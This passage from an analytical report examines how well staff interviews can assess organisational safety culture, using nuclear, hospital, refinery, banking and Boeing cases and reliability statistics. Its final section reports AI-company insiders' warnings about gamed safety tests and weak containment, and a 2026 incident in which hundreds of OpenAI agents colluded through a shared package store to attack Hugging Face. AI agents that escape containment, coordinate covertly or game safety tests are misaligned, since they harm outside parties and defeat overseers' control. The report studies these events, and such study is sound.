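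Davis-Besse therefore can't count as a failure of interview-based assessment, because nobody had done one for the ratings. A method was already available. Researchers had developed it with NRC support in 1991, and consultants who later assessed the plant used it, combining interviews, a survey and observation.

The NRC's resident inspectors knew about several of the signs. FirstEnergy had to clean boric acid out of its air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although they had seldom needed cleaning before. Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and rust appeared in their filters. In 1999 NRC inspectors praised the company's efforts to find the cause and described the problem as a "distraction to plant personnel". The company came to treat cleaning the coolers as routine maintenance.

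A FirstEnergy official said that in 2000 he had shown one of the inspectors a report with photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor lid. The inspector didn't remember the report, but told GAO that he wouldn't have considered the condition significant and would have assumed the company would clean the lid before restarting the reactor. An interviewer can therefore be told a crucial fact and fail to act on it because he doesn't understand what the employee is describing.

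The cleaning is the best example of something interviews might have uncovered. According to the company's work orders and later reports, the staff had cleaned the lid. They had not actually removed all the acid, because the schedule for restarting the plant limited how long they could work on it. An official who asked the cleaners whether they had finished, and if not, what had stopped them, could have learned that the record was wrong and why. This is only a guess about what they would have said, and they may not have thought the remaining acid mattered.

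The good ratings also made it less likely that anyone would ask questions. GAO found that plants with a good reputation received much less attention at the NRC's regional meetings, and that regional staff were busy with plants that had known problems. For much of the period, the NRC's regional office had no senior project engineer for Davis-Besse. Even a full team could have missed the signs, since a plant typically produces several hundred problem reports each month.

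GAO knew in hindsight which of those reports mattered. In a letter about the draft, the NRC (2004) complained that GAO had not given a balanced account of the NRC's actions. But the main fact in GAO's criticism, that the ratings did not directly assess safety culture, doesn't depend on hindsight.

### Mid Staffordshire's passable ratings

Mid Staffordshire was an English hospital trust that badly neglected patients between about 2005 and 2009. Some went without food, water or pain relief, and receptionists without clinical training decided which emergency patients to treat first. During this period the Healthcare Commission, the official inspectorate, rated the quality of the trust's services "fair". In February 2008 Monitor, the regulator of the NHS's more independent hospitals, gave the trust foundation status, which was meant for well-run organisations.

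The commission's ratings relied heavily on hospitals' own declarations that they met official standards, which it checked against data and a limited number of inspections. Monitor met the trust's board but concentrated on its finances and management. Neither relied on asking a fair sample of nurses and doctors what happened on their wards.

Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, submitted about 100 reports of problems. Doctors also complained, and staff gave worrying answers in the NHS's annual survey. The barrister Robert Francis, who led two later inquiries, described a culture in which people feared the consequences of speaking up and managers concentrated on targets and money.

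The commission began a detailed investigation in 2008, after noticing high death rates and hearing complaints from patients' families. It interviewed staff and, in March 2009, published a damning report that reached a very different conclusion from its earlier one. The change cannot be attributed to the interviews alone, because the investigators also had the death rates and the families' accounts by then.

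Officials could have learned a good deal from the existing incident reports and survey without interviewing anyone. Interviews might have helped most by making that evidence harder to overlook, because two nurses describing the same shift to an inspector are harder to dismiss than a low score on a questionnaire.

### Assessments made after the failure

FirstEnergy first ran its own survey of Davis-Besse employees, in August 2002. According to Alexander, it then developed its own colour-coded ratings of safety culture, using measures such as errors per 10,000 hours worked. It also agreed to an outside assessment as part of its plan to restart the plant.

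Performance, Safety, and Health Associates' *Safety Culture Evaluation of the Davis-Besse Nuclear Power Station* (2003) describes the outside assessors' work. They asked for 96 interviews and held 88, each lasting about an hour. Six of the eight interviews that didn't take place would have been with people in operations, the department that runs the reactor. The assessors also surveyed the staff and watched them at work.

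The consultants found that employees recognised safety as a value but didn't all understand or accept it in the same way. Attitudes differed between work groups and between managers and staff. Nearly a year after the discovery of the hole, and despite a major effort by the company to improve, none of the five characteristics the consultants looked for, such as clear accountability and learning from past mistakes, was yet clearly evident.

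Before they arrived, the consultants read the company's analyses of how the corrosion happened and used them to choose which kinds of behaviour to assess. This was sensible preparation, but it made them likely to find the weaknesses that others had already blamed. Their more useful finding, from the interviews and survey, was that many staff had not yet absorbed the message, even though the company now had new policies and new managers.

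The NRC let the plant restart in March 2004, on condition that independent assessors examine its safety culture every year for five years. The plant has had no comparable damage to its reactor since. Its safety culture may have improved, but better inspections of reactor lids, which the NRC had begun to require, could also explain this. In 2006 FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary agreed to pay $28 million over false statements its staff had made to the NRC before the damage was discovered, so the company's written assurances had been less reliable than they seemed.

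After the Texas City explosion, the US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, urged BP to set up an independent panel. BP commissioned and paid for one, chaired by James Baker, a former secretary of state. In January 2007 the panel reported on all five of BP's American refineries. It had interviewed hundreds of people, from refinery operators to executives, surveyed the workforce and hired technical experts to inspect the sites.

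The panel concluded that BP had mistaken a falling rate of personal injuries for evidence that it was controlling the risk of fires and explosions. It found that managers had not established trust and open communication at the Texas City, Toledo and Whiting refineries, but that the atmosphere was generally good at Carson and very good at Cherry Point.

These differences make the panel's work more convincing than most assessments after a disaster. Its members knew that BP had just had a fatal explosion and could easily have condemned the whole company, but they distinguished between sites that had the same owner and many of the same written policies. Interviews ought to reveal differences of this sort.

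Later events only partly test these findings. In 2009 the US workplace safety agency proposed fines of $87 million because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it had promised. In 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people, but the rig was working for a part of BP's business that the panel had not examined. A fire at the Toledo refinery killed two workers in 2022, but that was 15 years after the findings, so it would be far-fetched to treat it as confirmation.

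The Australian inquiry concerned financial misconduct rather than physical danger. In August 2017 the government's financial intelligence agency accused the Commonwealth Bank of breaking money-laundering rules thousands of times. The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises banks, appointed three outside experts to examine the bank's governance and culture. They interviewed directors, executives and other staff, and studied the bank's internal documents.

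In their April 2018 report, they concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses" of the bank. They described colleagues so courteous and trusting that they rarely challenged one another. This reluctance would be hard to find in documents, because minutes of a meeting where nobody objects look much the same whether members agree or are just being polite.

APRA required the bank to hold an extra A$1 billion of capital. It halved that requirement in 2020 and removed it in 2022, after the bank completed a long programme of reforms. APRA evidently found the diagnosis useful, but it had commissioned the inquiry and also decided when the problem was solved, so its satisfaction does not independently confirm the diagnosis.

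APRA then asked 36 other banks, insurers and pension funds to assess themselves against the same report. Many reported similar weaknesses, though few had suffered a comparable scandal. The complacency that seemed to explain the Commonwealth Bank's troubles was apparently common in the industry, so it can't fully explain why this bank got into so much trouble and others didn't.

### Boeing's third accident

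The expert panel on Boeing does not fit neatly into either group. Congress ordered the review in 2020, after two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) convened the panel in early 2023. On 5 January 2024, when the panel had nearly finished its work, a plug covering an unused exit blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight, without killing anyone. The panel published its report on 26 February.

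The reviewers held more than 250 interviews, visited six Boeing sites and read over 4,000 pages of company documents. They found a disconnect between senior managers and other employees on safety culture. Many staff doubted that they could report problems without retaliation, and some didn't understand their part in the company's safety system.

Boeing had reorganised the management of employees who check aircraft designs on the FAA's behalf, to protect them from interference. The experts acknowledged the improvement but found that managers could still retaliate through salaries and the ranking of staff for layoffs, a weakness that an organisation chart would not have shown.

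Most of the interviews took place before the blowout, so it could not have influenced those interviewees. But the report was finished after the blowout, and it says that the recent quality problems had increased its authors' concern. Readers can't tell how much milder the report would otherwise have been.

The National Transportation Safety Board later found that four bolts were missing from the exit panel. Factory workers had removed the panel for a repair and made no record of doing so. In June 2025 the board blamed Boeing for failing to give its factory workers adequate training, guidance and oversight. This finding broadly supports what the experts had heard about confusing procedures and poor communication, though they had not been looking for missing bolts. Their assessment is better evidence than a report written entirely after an accident, but the two earlier crashes had already shown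 that Boeing had serious problems.

### What the missed failures have in common

Davis-Besse and Mid Staffordshire are the clearest cases of ratings that missed problems. In both, officials relied largely on information the organisation had supplied about itself, not on interviews with ordinary staff about safety culture. Employees knew things that should have worried a regulator, but what they knew appeared in sources that had little effect on the rating, such as a nurse's incident reports.

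The NRC sent its limited staff to plants with known problems, so a good rating made further questions less likely. This was a reasonable use of staff, but it relied on the ratings being accurate. An AI agency that interviewed only developers with recent incidents would run the same risk.

Interviews might not have prevented either failure. Davis-Besse's staff had got used to the boric acid, and one of the NRC's inspectors wouldn't have understood the photographs. Somebody would also have needed to act on what the interviewers heard. At NASA and Texas City, workers told assessors their fears, and the assessors reported them to the people in charge, but the accidents still happened.

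In 1996 NASA's standing safety panel reviewed a plan to hand much of the shuttle work to a single contractor, and concluded that the cuts had not created unacceptable risks. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board observed that these "passing grades proved temporary". It is hard to say whether the panel was wrong or whether its judgement was right for 1996, because the effects of the contract took years to appear.

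### Why famous cases cannot give a success rate

In the table, nearly every assessment that used interviews was unfavourable, and an accident or scandal came before or after each one. But these cases are famous because of the failures, so they don't show that interviews are very good at detecting danger. If assessors had interviewed the staff of a well-run refinery in 2005 and found nothing alarming, and nothing had then gone wrong, hardly anyone would have written about it. The Telos report was an internal document that became widely known only because investigators examined it after the explosion.

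Suppose assessors interview staff at 100 companies, warn that 40 have a weak safety culture, and pass the other 60. Over the next five years, four of the companies that received a warning and one that passed have a major accident. Only four of the 40 warnings, or one in ten, came before an accident. Yet the assessors' record will seem excellent to a journalist who looks only at the accidents, because four of the five came after a warning.

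In this example the interviews are still useful, because an accident was six times as likely at a company that had received a warning. But working that out requires a record of the other 95 companies as well as the five accidents, and no such record exists for the cases in the table.

Large organisations are also reviewed so often that almost any accident will have been preceded by a warning. NASA's safety arrangements received critical reports in 1990, 2000 and 2002, as well as the favourable one in 1996. If a shuttle had been lost in 1992 instead of 2003, people would have quoted the 1990 report as the warning NASA ignored.

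Warnings that aren't followed by an accident are also hard to judge. After the loss of Columbia, some observers of NASA's preparations to fly again reported, in a document published by SpaceRef, that worrying features of its culture were "still pervasive throughout the human spaceflight programs". The shuttle flew 22 more missions without losing a crew. Perhaps the observers were too gloomy, or NASA took their criticism seriously, or it was lucky. If a warning leads managers to fix a problem, it will look like a false alarm when judged only by the number of accidents.

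To find out how often these assessments are right, researchers would need to record all of them, including the favourable ones, before anyone knew the outcome, and then follow all the organisations for years. An agency could start such a record for AI developers with its first interviews. But there are so few frontier developers that the agency would need a long time to learn whether its judgements were better than guesses, even if serious accidents were fairly common.

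## How consistent and accurate are judgements based on interviews?

It would take years to find out how often an agency's judgements about AI developers are right, but researchers can test parts of the method sooner. An interview-based assessment can fail because assessors interpret the same evidence differently, because they interview nobody who knows about a problem, or because staff's impressions are only weakly related to how safe the organisation is.

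### Do assessors agree?

Inter-rater agreement is the extent to which two assessors who see the same evidence reach the same judgement. The obvious measure, the percentage of cases on which they agree, can make bad assessors look good.

Suppose two assessors read interview notes from 100 teams and rate each team's safety culture as adequate or inadequate. Each rates 80 teams adequate, and they agree on 70 of the 100.

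| | Second assessor: adequate | Second assessor: inadequate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assessor: adequate | 65 | 15 | 80 |
| First assessor: inadequate | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

Seventy per cent sounds respectable. But if both assessors had handed out their 80 "adequate" ratings at random, they would both have said "adequate" 64 per cent of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both "inadequate" 4 per cent of the time (0.2 × 0.2). They would therefore have agreed on 68 per cent of teams by luck. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, measures how much better than luck they did, as a share of the improvement that was possible:

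kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.06

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In this example, each assessor rated 20 teams inadequate. Only five teams were on both lists, and chance alone would have produced four, so whether a team gets a warning depends almost entirely on which assessor reads the notes.

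Some statisticians dislike kappa because it can be very low even when assessors hardly ever disagree. If two assessors each flag two teams out of 100, with no overlap, they agree on 96 per cent of teams but kappa is slightly below zero. An agency should still take the low kappa seriously, because the few bad teams are the ones it wants to find.

The most detailed figures come from a study of hospital inspectors in England. Boyd, Addicott and colleagues (2016), in *Are inspectors' assessments reliable?*, gave ten short extracts from old inspection reports to people who had recently inspected hospitals for the Care Quality Commission, which regulates English health services. The 286 inspectors who completed the task rated each extract on a four-point scale from "inadequate" to "outstanding" and decided whether it was mainly about safety, effectiveness, caring, responsiveness or leadership.

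The researchers used Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement as kappa does, but can also handle many assessors and gives less weight to small disagreements than to large ones. Individual inspectors scored about 0.79 for their ratings but only 0.34 for classifying what an extract was about. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, advised researchers to rely on data that score at least 0.80 and to draw only tentative conclusions from data that score between 0.67 and 0.80. By that standard, the inspectors' ratings fell just short of reliable, and their classifications were too inconsistent to support even tentative conclusions.

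The results behind these averages varied a lot between extracts. One extract was easy to rate, and 93 per cent of inspectors judged it "good". On another, 51 per cent chose "requires improvement" and 48 per cent chose "good".

Officials judging AI companies would probably agree with each other less than the inspectors did. The extracts ranged widely in quality, which made them easier to rank, while the leading AI developers may be much more alike. The inspectors also all read the same text, whereas two officials visiting a developer would talk to different people and ask different follow-up questions, so they could disagree simply because they had heard different answers.

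Boyd and colleagues simulated groups of five inspectors by combining individual answers, mostly by majority vote, which raised alpha to 0.85 for ratings and 0.55 for subjects. The simulated groups had no discussion, which could improve the judgement if someone points out a fact that the others missed, or make it worse if everyone defers to the most senior person.

### What do inspectors disagree about?

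Inspectors' professional backgrounds explained very little of the disagreement. The researchers also watched inspections and interviewed inspectors, and found that many were unsure what the ratings meant.

One inspection team argued about a hospital department that had suffered three "never events" (serious incidents that should never happen) in six months. One inspector asked how anybody could call the department good. Another had never seen better measures to prevent further incidents. The Commission's policy was to rate the current quality of care, but some inspectors gave hospitals credit for improving. Officials could have the same argument about an AI developer that had three serious incidents and responded very well to all of them.

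Inspectors found leadership the hardest to rate. One inspector, a hospital's medical director, said there was very little quantitative data on it, so the rating depended mainly on "what one hears". The director was also unsure which level of leadership to judge. An assessment of safety culture that relied on interviews would have both problems.

Boyd and colleagues also reviewed earlier research, which had mixed results. Two teams that assessed a large Australian teaching hospital at the same time largely agreed. Nursing home inspectors agreed well in Australia and poorly in the United States. The difference may be because a few broad standards are easier to apply consistently than many detailed ones, since inspectors can keep them all in mind and discuss whether they have enough evidence for each.

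Dutch studies suggest that a highly structured form doesn't ensure that inspectors agree. Nursing home inspectors who used one differed significantly on 14 of 25 criteria. They interpreted the criteria in widely different ways, as did hospital inspectors who used a much looser form. The research suggests inspectors may agree more if they first meet to discuss what the criteria mean.

There is less evidence about nuclear and aviation inspectors. When researchers developed ONR's safety culture questionnaire, 67 of its inspectors gave 186 ratings of safety performance at 15 nuclear organisations, or about 12 per organisation. In *Development of a Nuclear Industry Safety Culture Inventory (NISCI)*, Siegl, Clarke and colleagues used these ratings to group the organisations, but they don't report in the main text how closely the inspectors agreed.

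For a master's thesis, *How Do Inspectors Assess Another Organization's Safety Culture?*, Svensson (2010) interviewed 13 inspectors at a European aviation authority and found that they had no standard method. They used the idea of safety culture to explore how the informal side of an organisation affected safety, rather than assessing it as a separate item. That may be a good way to understand an airline, but researchers can't measure how often assessors agree unless the assessors are rating the same thing.

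Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that assessors are right, because two people with the same training can miss the same problem, as the NRC's staff did at Davis-Besse. Disagreement is more conclusive, because when two assessors contradict each other, at least one of them is wrong.

### Would interviewers meet anyone who knows?

Suppose 5 per cent of a developer's staff know that managers suppressed a safety concern. If interviewers choose 20 staff at random, the chance that none of them knows about it is 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent. The chance that at least one knows is therefore about 64 per cent.

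Some staff who know about a safety concern will keep quiet, perhaps because they fear retaliation. If 5 per cent of interviewees know about the concern and only half of them would speak, each interview has a 2.5 per cent chance of revealing it.

| Number of random interviews | Chance of hearing about the concern if everyone who knows would speak | Chance if only half would speak |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 22% |
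| 20 | 64% | 40% |
| 45 | 90% | 68% |
| 91 | 99% | 90% |

The table assumes that officials choose interviewees at random from a large staff. In a company of only 100 people, where five know, 20 interviews would reach at least one of them 68 per cent of the time, only slightly more often than the 64 per cent for a large staff.

The table also assumes that each person decides independently whether to speak, which is more doubtful. The people who know about the concern may all work for the same manager and be equally afraid of her. If there is a 50 per cent chance that all of them would talk, and otherwise none would, twenty interviews would reveal the concern 32 per cent of the time. Interviewing the entire company would raise that only to 50 per cent.

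Five per cent may also be too optimistic. If a company has 2,000 employees and only five of them saw a worrying test result, 20 random interviews have about a 5 per cent chance of including one of the five. But if all five belong to a testing team of 25 people, ten random interviews within that team would reach at least one of them 94 per cent of the time, and would reveal the result 69 per cent of the time if only half of those who knew would speak. This is a strong argument for interviewing more people in the departments closest to a problem, as the NRC does, though this works only if officials can guess which departments those are.

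These calculations do not apply if the company picks the interviewees. A company that knows who objected can leave them out, and then no number of interviews will reach them. It can also bias the list without meaning to, because a manager asked to suggest people who can explain the testing process will naturally think of confident, senior employees who get on well with management. If only 1 per cent of the people on the manager's list know about the concern, 20 interviews have an 18 per cent chance of including one of them, and a 90 per cent chance requires 230 interviews. The officials may never realise that the list was biased, because 20 reassuring interviews would sound much the same if the company were safe.

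Hearing about a concern from one person may not be enough either, since that person could be mistaken. If 5 per cent of staff know about the concern, the chance that 20 interviews will include at least two of them is only 26 per cent. If only half of those who know would mention it, the chance of hearing about it from at least two people falls to 9 per cent.

Finding out how common an opinion is takes even more interviews. If four out of 20 randomly chosen employees say that managers discourage bad news, the share of all staff who would say so could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 44 per cent.

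Colleagues also disagree with one another a great deal. Morrow, Koves and Barnes (2014), in *Exploring the relationship between safety culture and safety performance*, surveyed staff at 63 American nuclear sites, nearly all of those in operation. Their figures imply that about 6 per cent of the variation in individual answers came from differences between sites, and the rest from differences among people at the same site.

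Averaging the answers made them much more reliable. With about 46 people per site, the averages had a reliability of roughly 0.73, where 1 would mean that another random sample of staff would put the sites in the same order. That implies a reliability of about 0.5 with 16 people, the number of interviews that ONR suggests. An hour's conversation reveals much more than a questionnaire, so this comparison slightly understates the value of interviews. But the comparison is still a good reason not to rank companies on the general impressions of 16 employees.

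### What interviews added at two German plants

*Digging deeper! Insights from a multi-method assessment of safety culture* (Schöbel, Klostermann and colleagues, 2017) used questionnaires and interviews at the same two nuclear plants, with a method based on Schein's three levels of culture.

The researchers first asked middle managers which of 64 safety practices their plant actually followed. They then gave all staff a questionnaire on the practices that seemed relevant, asking how far the plant followed each one and how far it ideally should. Around 40 per cent of staff answered. Where many of them saw a large gap between the two, the researchers interviewed employees about its causes and consequences. They held 15 interviews at one plant and 12 at the other, each lasting about an hour, and then discussed the results with staff in day-long workshops.

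The questionnaires gave similar results for the two plants. They identified eight gaps at the first plant and three at the second, and all three were also among the first plant's eight. For example, staff at both plants thought that management did too little to replace expertise when people left.

The interviews and workshops pointed to different causes at the two plants. At one, new employees were too busy with extra tasks to learn their predecessors' jobs properly, because everyone assumed that colleagues should help one another. At the other, staff assumed that expertise was hard to pass on and that the plant had to bring in outside experts, but it had trouble hiring them. A better training scheme for new employees might have helped the first plant but done little for the second.

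At the first plant, 41 per cent of respondents saw a large gap between how the plant treated people who reported errors and how it should treat them. Interviewees described subtle blame that was unrelated to the official reporting system. Workshop participants traced it to the daily morning meeting, where top managers criticised individuals and departments for errors that nobody had reported. Earlier attempts to encourage reporting had missed this because they concentrated on the reporting system.

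Such findings make interviews worthwhile, but the study doesn't show that they were correct. The researchers report "adequate validity", meaning that participants rated the method and its results fairly well. When they asked workshop participants whether the diagrams of causes described their plant's safety culture, the average answers were 4.77 and 4.83 on a scale from 1 to 7. The researchers compared these scores with a midpoint of 3.5, but the midpoint of that scale is 4, so participants endorsed the diagrams less strongly than the comparison suggests. No second team repeated the interviews to see whether it would find the same causes.

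The interviewees were also volunteers whom the researchers call "motivated insiders", and a government can't count on finding such people at an AI company. No one learned whether acting on the findings would have made the plants safer, because Germany decided to close its nuclear plants after the Fukushima accident and staff lost interest in making the changes.

### Do staff's impressions track safety?

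Researchers who have compared what staff say with safety records have mostly used questionnaires, so their results support interviews only indirectly. If staff's opinions are unrelated to safety, interviewing them about those opinions is pointless. But even a strong relation wouldn't show that interviewers hear the same opinions or interpret them correctly.

An earlier NRC review found that evidence linking safety culture to safe operation was easier to find for chemical plants than for nuclear plants. Morrow and colleagues helped to fill that gap by surveying staff at nuclear sites. In the summer of 2010 they asked about 100 randomly chosen people at each site how far they agreed with statements about safety there, and 48 per cent responded. The researchers call what they measured safety culture, though it is closer to safety climate.

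They then compared each site's average score with 11 measures of performance in 2010 and again in 2011. A correlation of −1 would mean that sites with better scores always had proportionately fewer problems, and 0 would mean no relationship.

| Measure of performance | Correlation with overall score, 2010 | Correlation with overall score, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned reactor shutdowns | −0.37 | −0.27 |
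| Chemical impurities in plant systems | −0.27 | −0.45 |
| Events caused by human error | −0.36 | −0.22 (not significant) |
| Production lost to unplanned events | −0.11 (not significant) | −0.31 |
| Safety complaints to the NRC by staff | −0.21 (not significant) | −0.36 |
| Level of extra NRC oversight | −0.23 (not significant) | −0.30 |
| Workplace accident rate | 0.01 (not significant) | −0.25 (not significant) |

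Of the 22 correlations with the overall score, 13 were statistically significant, whereas chance alone would produce about one. Some of the measures depend on the opinions of staff or inspectors, but unplanned shutdowns and chemical impurities are much more objective. The whole pattern is therefore unlikely to be due to chance alone.

The correlations are modest, however. Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation that two measures have in common, so the 2010 score shared about 14 per cent of its variation with shutdowns that year and 7 per cent with shutdowns the next. If an agency used a score that had a correlation of 0.3 with safety to pick the less safe half of a large group of companies, about 60 per cent of its picks would be correct. Picking at random would get 50 per cent right.

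Some of the relationships didn't last. In 2010, sites where staff praised their training tended to have fewer shutdowns (a correlation of −0.46), but in 2011 the correlation was close to zero (−0.09).

Accident rates showed no significant link in either year. Morrow and colleagues suggest that ordinary workplace injuries may be a poor measure of how well a plant manages nuclear safety. This explanation suits their argument, and they might have counted the opposite result as support. But the injury rate at BP's Texas City refinery was also a misleading measure of how well the refinery managed major hazards.

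Nearly everybody in the survey agreed strongly with statements such as "it is my responsibility to raise nuclear safety concerns". Scores on this group of questions averaged 6.54 out of 7 and had little connection with most measures of performance. Interviewers would probably learn just as little by asking AI engineers whether they personally care about safety.

Other industries show links of a similar size. Morrow and colleagues cite three meta-analyses, which pool the results of earlier studies. Christian and colleagues (2009) found an average correlation of −0.39 across six studies between an organisation's safety climate and outcomes such as accidents, after correcting for measurement error. Beus and colleagues (2010) found −0.24 for injury rates across 11 studies. Sharon Clarke (2006) found correlations of 0.22 in size across 25 studies that looked back at accidents, and 0.35 across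 six that followed workers forward in time.

The meta-analyses found stronger links, from 0.43 to 0.61, between safety climate and how safely employees said they worked. Those figures probably overstate how well the method works, because the same people answered both sets of questions, and their mood or wish to please could have affected both sets of answers.

ONR's questionnaire has the same weakness. Siegl and colleagues report that staff's answers about safety culture explained 48 per cent of the variation in how the same staff rated their organisation's safety performance. They wanted to use accident and incident records instead, but found no fair way to compare them across sites, partly because an organisation that encourages reporting will record more incidents.

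The project used ONR inspectors' ratings instead. The organisations that inspectors rated highly also scored better on the questionnaire. ONR's own account of the project, *Development of a safety culture model and measure* (Shaw, 2023), describes this as predicting safety performance. But the inspectors' ratings are opinions too, and an inspector may rate a site low because staff there have complained to them for years. The result does show that inspectors and staff tend to have similar views of the same organisations, which is mildly encouraging for interviews.

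Frontier developers are too few for a study of this kind. Mearns and colleagues (2003) surveyed 13 offshore oil and gas installations and found links with accidents in the expected direction, but none was statistically significant. With 13 organisations, a correlation has to be larger than about 0.55 to be significant at the usual threshold. With five, it has to exceed about 0.88, which is far stronger than anything researchers have found in other industries.

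### When an accident changes what staff say

A poor safety culture can cause accidents, but an accident can also make staff think worse of the safety culture, which researchers call reverse causation. Employees who have just seen a colleague hurt, or watched managers look for someone to blame, will probably give more negative answers than they would have before the accident.

The effect can also work in a company's favour. Staff who have gone years without an accident may conclude that their managers are doing something right, as NASA staff did before the loss of Columbia. When staff judge the culture by the safety record, an interviewer who asks for their opinion learns little beyond the record itself.

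This objection applies to Morrow and colleagues' 2010 figures. Staff answered the survey between June and August, but the performance figures cover the whole year, so a shutdown in March could have lowered a site's survey score. The 2011 figures are better evidence because they cover events after the survey. Even so, a plant with worn-out equipment may have unplanned shutdowns every year. The 2010 shutdowns could make staff answer the survey more pessimistically, and the equipment could cause more shutdowns in 2011 whatever the culture.

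A better test would be whether, among sites with equally good records in 2010, those with lower survey scores did worse in 2011. Morrow and colleagues didn't run this test, and they say their results can't establish cause. *An Empirical Analysis of Human Performance and Nuclear Safety Culture* (2006), a study for the NRC, recognised the same problem and tested both whether staff's safety complaints predicted human performance problems at nuclear plants and whether those problems predicted complaints.

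The meta-analyses disagree. Clarke found that the link between safety climate and accidents was stronger in studies that counted only later accidents, which would not be expected if the link arose only because accidents change people's answers. Beus and colleagues found that past injuries predicted an organisation's safety climate better than the climate predicted future injuries. Probably accidents do change people's answers, and safety climate also affects later accidents.

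In a five-year study, Neal and Griffin (2006) examined how safety climate relates to accidents. The climate in a work group predicted how motivated its members were to work safely, and this motivation influenced how they behaved. Their behaviour predicted accidents the following year, but the climate alone did not. This further supports asking people what they did instead of how they feel about the company.

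Asking about particular events also reduces, but doesn't remove, the problem of reverse causation, because an accident changes people's memories as well as their opinions. An engineer at OpenAI or Anthropic who is asked today whether the company took containment seriously can hardly ignore the escapes of summer 2026, but she can still say whom she warned in May and what they replied.

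## What have interviews and testimony from AI company staff shown so far?

The closest precedent for government interviews with AI developers' staff is a study that the US State Department commissioned in late 2022 from Gladstone AI, a four-person firm that briefs officials on AI. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the resulting report, bases its recommendations on thirteen months of work and conversations with more than 200 people. Other accounts of life inside the companies have come from a lawsuit, a law firm's inquiry, incident investigators, academic interviews and people who resigned.

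### What employees told Gladstone

The 200 included officials from three governments, cloud companies, safety organisations, security experts and "formal and informal contacts" at frontier developers. The executive summary does not give the number of developers' employees among them. It also includes a notice that the views are the authors' own and not the State Department's.

Perrigo (2024), in *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*, reported that the authors spoke to staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. The employees' worries, which the authors passed on without naming anyone, were serious:

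- One person worried about their company's approach to safety, which the authors described as "lax" and attributed to a desire not to slow down work on more powerful systems.
- Another thought their company could not contain an AI system with roughly human abilities, although it expected to build one fairly soon.
- Many technical staff privately judged that security at their companies was too weak to stop a sophisticated thief.
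- An expert with "direct knowledge" of one company believed it was gaming safety tests by adjusting its models to pass them.

In GZERO Media's *Avoiding extinction*, Jeremie Harris, Gladstone's chief executive, described how his team found people to speak to. They already knew who the main contributors to the field were, had spoken to many of them, and had friends at the leading developers. They tried to hear from company leaders and people sceptical of AI risk, as well as worried researchers, and they spoke to executive, policy, safety and capabilities teams.

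The search went beyond a few malcontents, and friendship probably made some people franker than they would have been with a stranger from a government agency. But the sample wasn't random. Harris told Perrigo that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid a catastrophe. Staff who thought their companies were doing fine had much less reason to seek out Gladstone.

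The worries also differ in how much the employees had seen for themselves. Somebody who works on containment can describe the measures in place but can only guess whether they would contain a system that doesn't exist yet. "Lax" is the authors' word, and an employee may only have inferred that the motive was a desire not to slow down. The expert on safety tests may have had the best evidence, but readers can't tell what the expert saw.

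The companies are unnamed, so readers can't compare them or tell whether two of the worries came from the same company. The companies couldn't say much in reply either, since each could reasonably have assumed that the worst remarks were about a competitor. None of the four immediately responded to Perrigo. But the anonymity was meant to protect employees, many of whom, according to Harris, thought they would lose influence over later decisions if they spoke publicly. Whistleblower law does little about that concern, which is different from fear of being fired.

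Gladstone may have been inclined to hear bad news, since its business is advising officials about AI and it had warned them of rapid progress before it won the contract. In a later press release, it quoted co-author Edouard Harris as saying that the team began somewhat sceptical of regulation and that company insiders changed their minds. This counts slightly in the report's favour, but he said it while promoting a policy guide for Congress. Some of what the team heard was encouraging. Jeremie Harris told GZERO Media that many executives and staff wanted a more balanced approach and would welcome safeguards.

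Critics mostly attacked the report's proposals rather than its interviews. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told *Time* that the government was extremely unlikely to adopt the report's proposed limit on the computing power used to train models. Gladstone's side answered similar criticism by saying that the numerical thresholds were only examples, in a comment on *On the Gladstone Report*, a review on the forum LessWrong. Neither the criticism nor the reply addressed whether the employees were right about their companies.

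### Did later events bear the warnings out?

The worry about security has the most support. In July 2024 the *New York Times* reported that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. OpenAI had told its employees in April 2023, so any of them who spoke to Gladstone afterwards may have been thinking of a real break-in. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models, so the incident supports the claim that outsiders could get in, but not Gladstone's suggestion that somebody might already have stolen a model.

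William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in September 2024 that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have got around the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. Unlike Gladstone's sources, he named the company and a model, so OpenAI could answer him and an investigator could check its old access settings.

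Events in the summer of 2026 seemed to bear out the worry about containment. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) described how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents hacking exercises and meant to keep them apart, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through a shared store of software packages. Around 700 joined the attack. Other agents from leading developers also broke into outside websites, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026).

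The escape at OpenAI is weak evidence that Gladstone's source was right. The source may have worked for Google DeepMind or Meta, in which case the escape has little bearing on the warning. Even if the source worked at OpenAI, the company's models and containment measures had changed a great deal between the warning and the escape. The source also feared that a company would lose control of a system with human-level abilities, whereas the agents of 2026 were working on hacking tasks, many of them impossible, with some of the usual safeguards against hacking deliberately switched off.

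The warning was also too vague to be proved wrong. It had no deadline and could have applied to any of several companies, so almost any escape would have seemed to confirm it.

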